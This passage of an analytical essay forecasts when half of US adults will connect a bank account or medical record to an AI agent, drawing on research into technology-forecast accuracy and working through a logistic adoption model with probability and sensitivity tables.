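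Medical records are a useful test of the dispute. By 2024, most US hospitals had opened their records to outside apps, but few patients used one to combine their records. An agent that explains a diagnosis could attract patients quickly if they stayed away because the apps did little for them, but it won't help much if they didn't want another company to have their records.

### The record of technology forecasts

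*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative methods. A related study for the US Department of Defense found that extending measured trends predicted timing better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

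Both findings imply that trust in agents is hard to forecast. The dates being forecast may be decades away, and the best methods need a series of past figures, but the companies have not published even one count of connected bank accounts.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of technology. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that in 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. That higher rate may not apply to public use of software agents, because Kahn and Wiener were predicting which innovations would appear, and an innovation can appear long before most people use it.

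Forecasters have found it harder to pick which inventions will become popular. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by MIT's *Technology Review*. Only four had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not chosen also had sales above $10 billion, including three above $100 billion.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to score because it can be compared with the true figure of about 6.1 billion.

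The same review found that long-range forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that few studies compared their forecasts with a simple method such as extending a trend. It concludes that the record so far shows little about how far ahead people can forecast. In the political scientist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert predictions, accuracy declined over three to five years, but by less than the review's author expected.

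Expert panels have their own weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists question framing, expert selection and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The 2% that the institute showed its panel may have been such an anchor. Even careful researchers can make mistakes with wording. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its description of a question that asked experts to predict what the panel itself would say in 2030 about AI's progress.

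Most of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast came late or not at all, and several well-known dates for self-driving cars were also too early. But experts have repeatedly moved their dates for human-level AI earlier, so these cases don't support a simple rule that predicted dates are too early.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google (2012): ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Selected members of the public began riding in 2017, with a safety driver; driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
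| Ford (2016): a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel, in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk (2019): over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in 2025 with a small fleet |

These are famous predictions by people who wanted to sell the cars, so they can't show how wrong a typical forecast was. Brin's prediction was right on a loose reading and three years too early on a strict one, yet in 2026 only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had recently used a robotaxi. Similarly, a forecast of when people will be able to use an agent with their bank account is a poor guide to when most of them will do so. The expert panel's forecast that robotaxis will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 will be a better test because it is about use.

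### A worked forecast

The following forecast illustrates the method. Several of its inputs are guesses, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

The question is what year half of US adults will first have a bank account or medical record connected to an AI agent. Read-only access is enough, but the connection must have been live for 30 days. An agent that a bank or hospital builds into its own app does not count.

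**Reference classes.** Online shopping took about eight years to grow from 10% to 50% of US adults. Online banking took about 12, and patient portals grew at roughly the same pace. Generative AI was much faster and probably reached half of working-age adults in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Rounding up to three years allows for people over 64, whom the surveys of working-age adults leave out. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be* reason in a similar way. One argument is that the spread of personal computers suggests 30% by 2030, and another is that jobs in construction or restaurants may limit how high the share can go.

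Nobody has published today's share, so this estimate assumes 3%, or about 8 million people. Muse had 10 million users in the United States and Canada by October. Many of them may have connected only an email account, but an unknown number of other people have connected ChatGPT.

**Time from 3% to 50%.** The reference classes start at 10%, so the forecast has to add the time needed to get there. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of M, the time between two shares is proportional to the change in ln(y / (M − y)). With a ceiling of 80%, close to the share who eventually shopped online, the calculation is:

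1. At 3%, the expression is ln(3/77), or −3.25. At 10% it is −1.95, and at 50% it is 0.51.
2. Going from 10% to 50% is a change of 2.46, and going from 3% to 50% is a change of 3.76.
3. Since 3.76 / 2.46 is about 1.53, each reference class's time has to be multiplied by 1.53.

The share of people who connect an agent to their financial or medical data may never reach 50%. Only 15% of Americans told SEON that they would share financial information with an agent, and apps that combine medical records have stayed rare. On the other hand, only about a quarter of people told Consumer Reports that nothing would make them comfortable with agents making financial decisions, and the question requires just one connection of either kind. A 35% chance of never reaching 50% seems reasonable, though that figure is a judgment. Because nobody can confirm "never", any date after 2049 counts as never in this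 forecast.

The remaining 65% is divided among the three speeds. Each speed's share is spread evenly over several years on either side of its calculated date, because no service will follow exactly the same timeline as another.

| Speed | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 3% to 50% | Range of dates | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like generative AI | 3 | 4.6 | 2029–2033 | 25% |
| Like online shopping | 8 | 12.2 | 2034–2043 | 25% |
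| Like online banking | 12 | 18.3 | 2040–2049 | 15% |
| Never, or after 2049 | | | | 35% |

Adding up the years gives the chance that half of adults will have a connection by each date.

| By the end of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2033 | 25% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2040 | 44% |
| 2045 | 59% |
| 2049 | 65% |

The chance passes 50% during 2042, but that year alone doesn't show how wide the forecast is. The forecast gives a one-in-four chance that this happens within seven years and a more than one-in-three chance that it doesn't happen before 2050.

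### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the middle year depends on it. If the chance of "never" changes, the probabilities of the three speeds scale in proportion. If the chance of generative AI's speed changes, "never" stays at 35% and only the other two speeds scale in proportion.

| Input | Original value | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's share | 3%: 2042 | 6%: 2039 | 1%: 2047 |
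| Chance of generative AI's speed | 25%: 2042 | 40%: 2040 | 10%: 2043 |
| Chance of never | 35%: 2042 | 55%: no date | 15%: 2039 |

The chance that a majority never connects their data matters most, because raising it to 55% leaves the forecast with no middle year. The chance that adoption matches generative AI's speed hardly affects the middle year, but it largely determines the near-term forecast. Raising it from 10% to 40% adds the same 30 points to the chance of a majority by the end of 2033. Speed therefore matters most to a bank planning for the next five years.

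The definition could affect the forecast more than any of these numbers, since counting agents built into hospitals' own portals could make the date many years earlier.

### What should change the forecast

A good poll about read-only access would be the cheapest new evidence. Suppose 55% of a random sample said they would let an agent read their bank account, and that result is three times as likely if the ceiling is above 50% as if it is below. The odds against "never" are now 65 to 35. Tripling the 65 gives 195 to 35, so the chance of "never" would fall from 35% to about 15%, and the middle year would move to 2039. If only 25% said yes, and that result were three times as likely if the ceiling is below 50%, the chance of "never" would rise to about 62%.

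Other observations should also move the forecast:

- *A published count of live connections.* If 10% of adults already had one, the three calculated dates would be late 2029, 2034 and 2038.
- *The rate at which people disconnect.* If more than about one user in six leaves each year, the rate at which use could no longer stay above half of adults in the earlier example, the chance of never should rise.
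- *A large leak of connected records.* The number of people still connected six months later would be better evidence than polls taken the same week.
- *Banks' and hospitals' own agents.* If these became popular, fewer people would need to connect an outside agent, so the chance of never should rise even though more people would be using agents.

The forecast can also be checked soon. By the end of 2028, about 13% of adults should have a connection if adoption moves at generative AI's speed, 5% at online shopping's and 4% at online banking's. A survey of 1,000 adults could easily distinguish 13% from 5%, and a result near 13% would make an early date much more likely. The survey could not reliably distinguish 5% from 4%, or show whether a slow start would lead to a majority in the 2040s or level off far below half.
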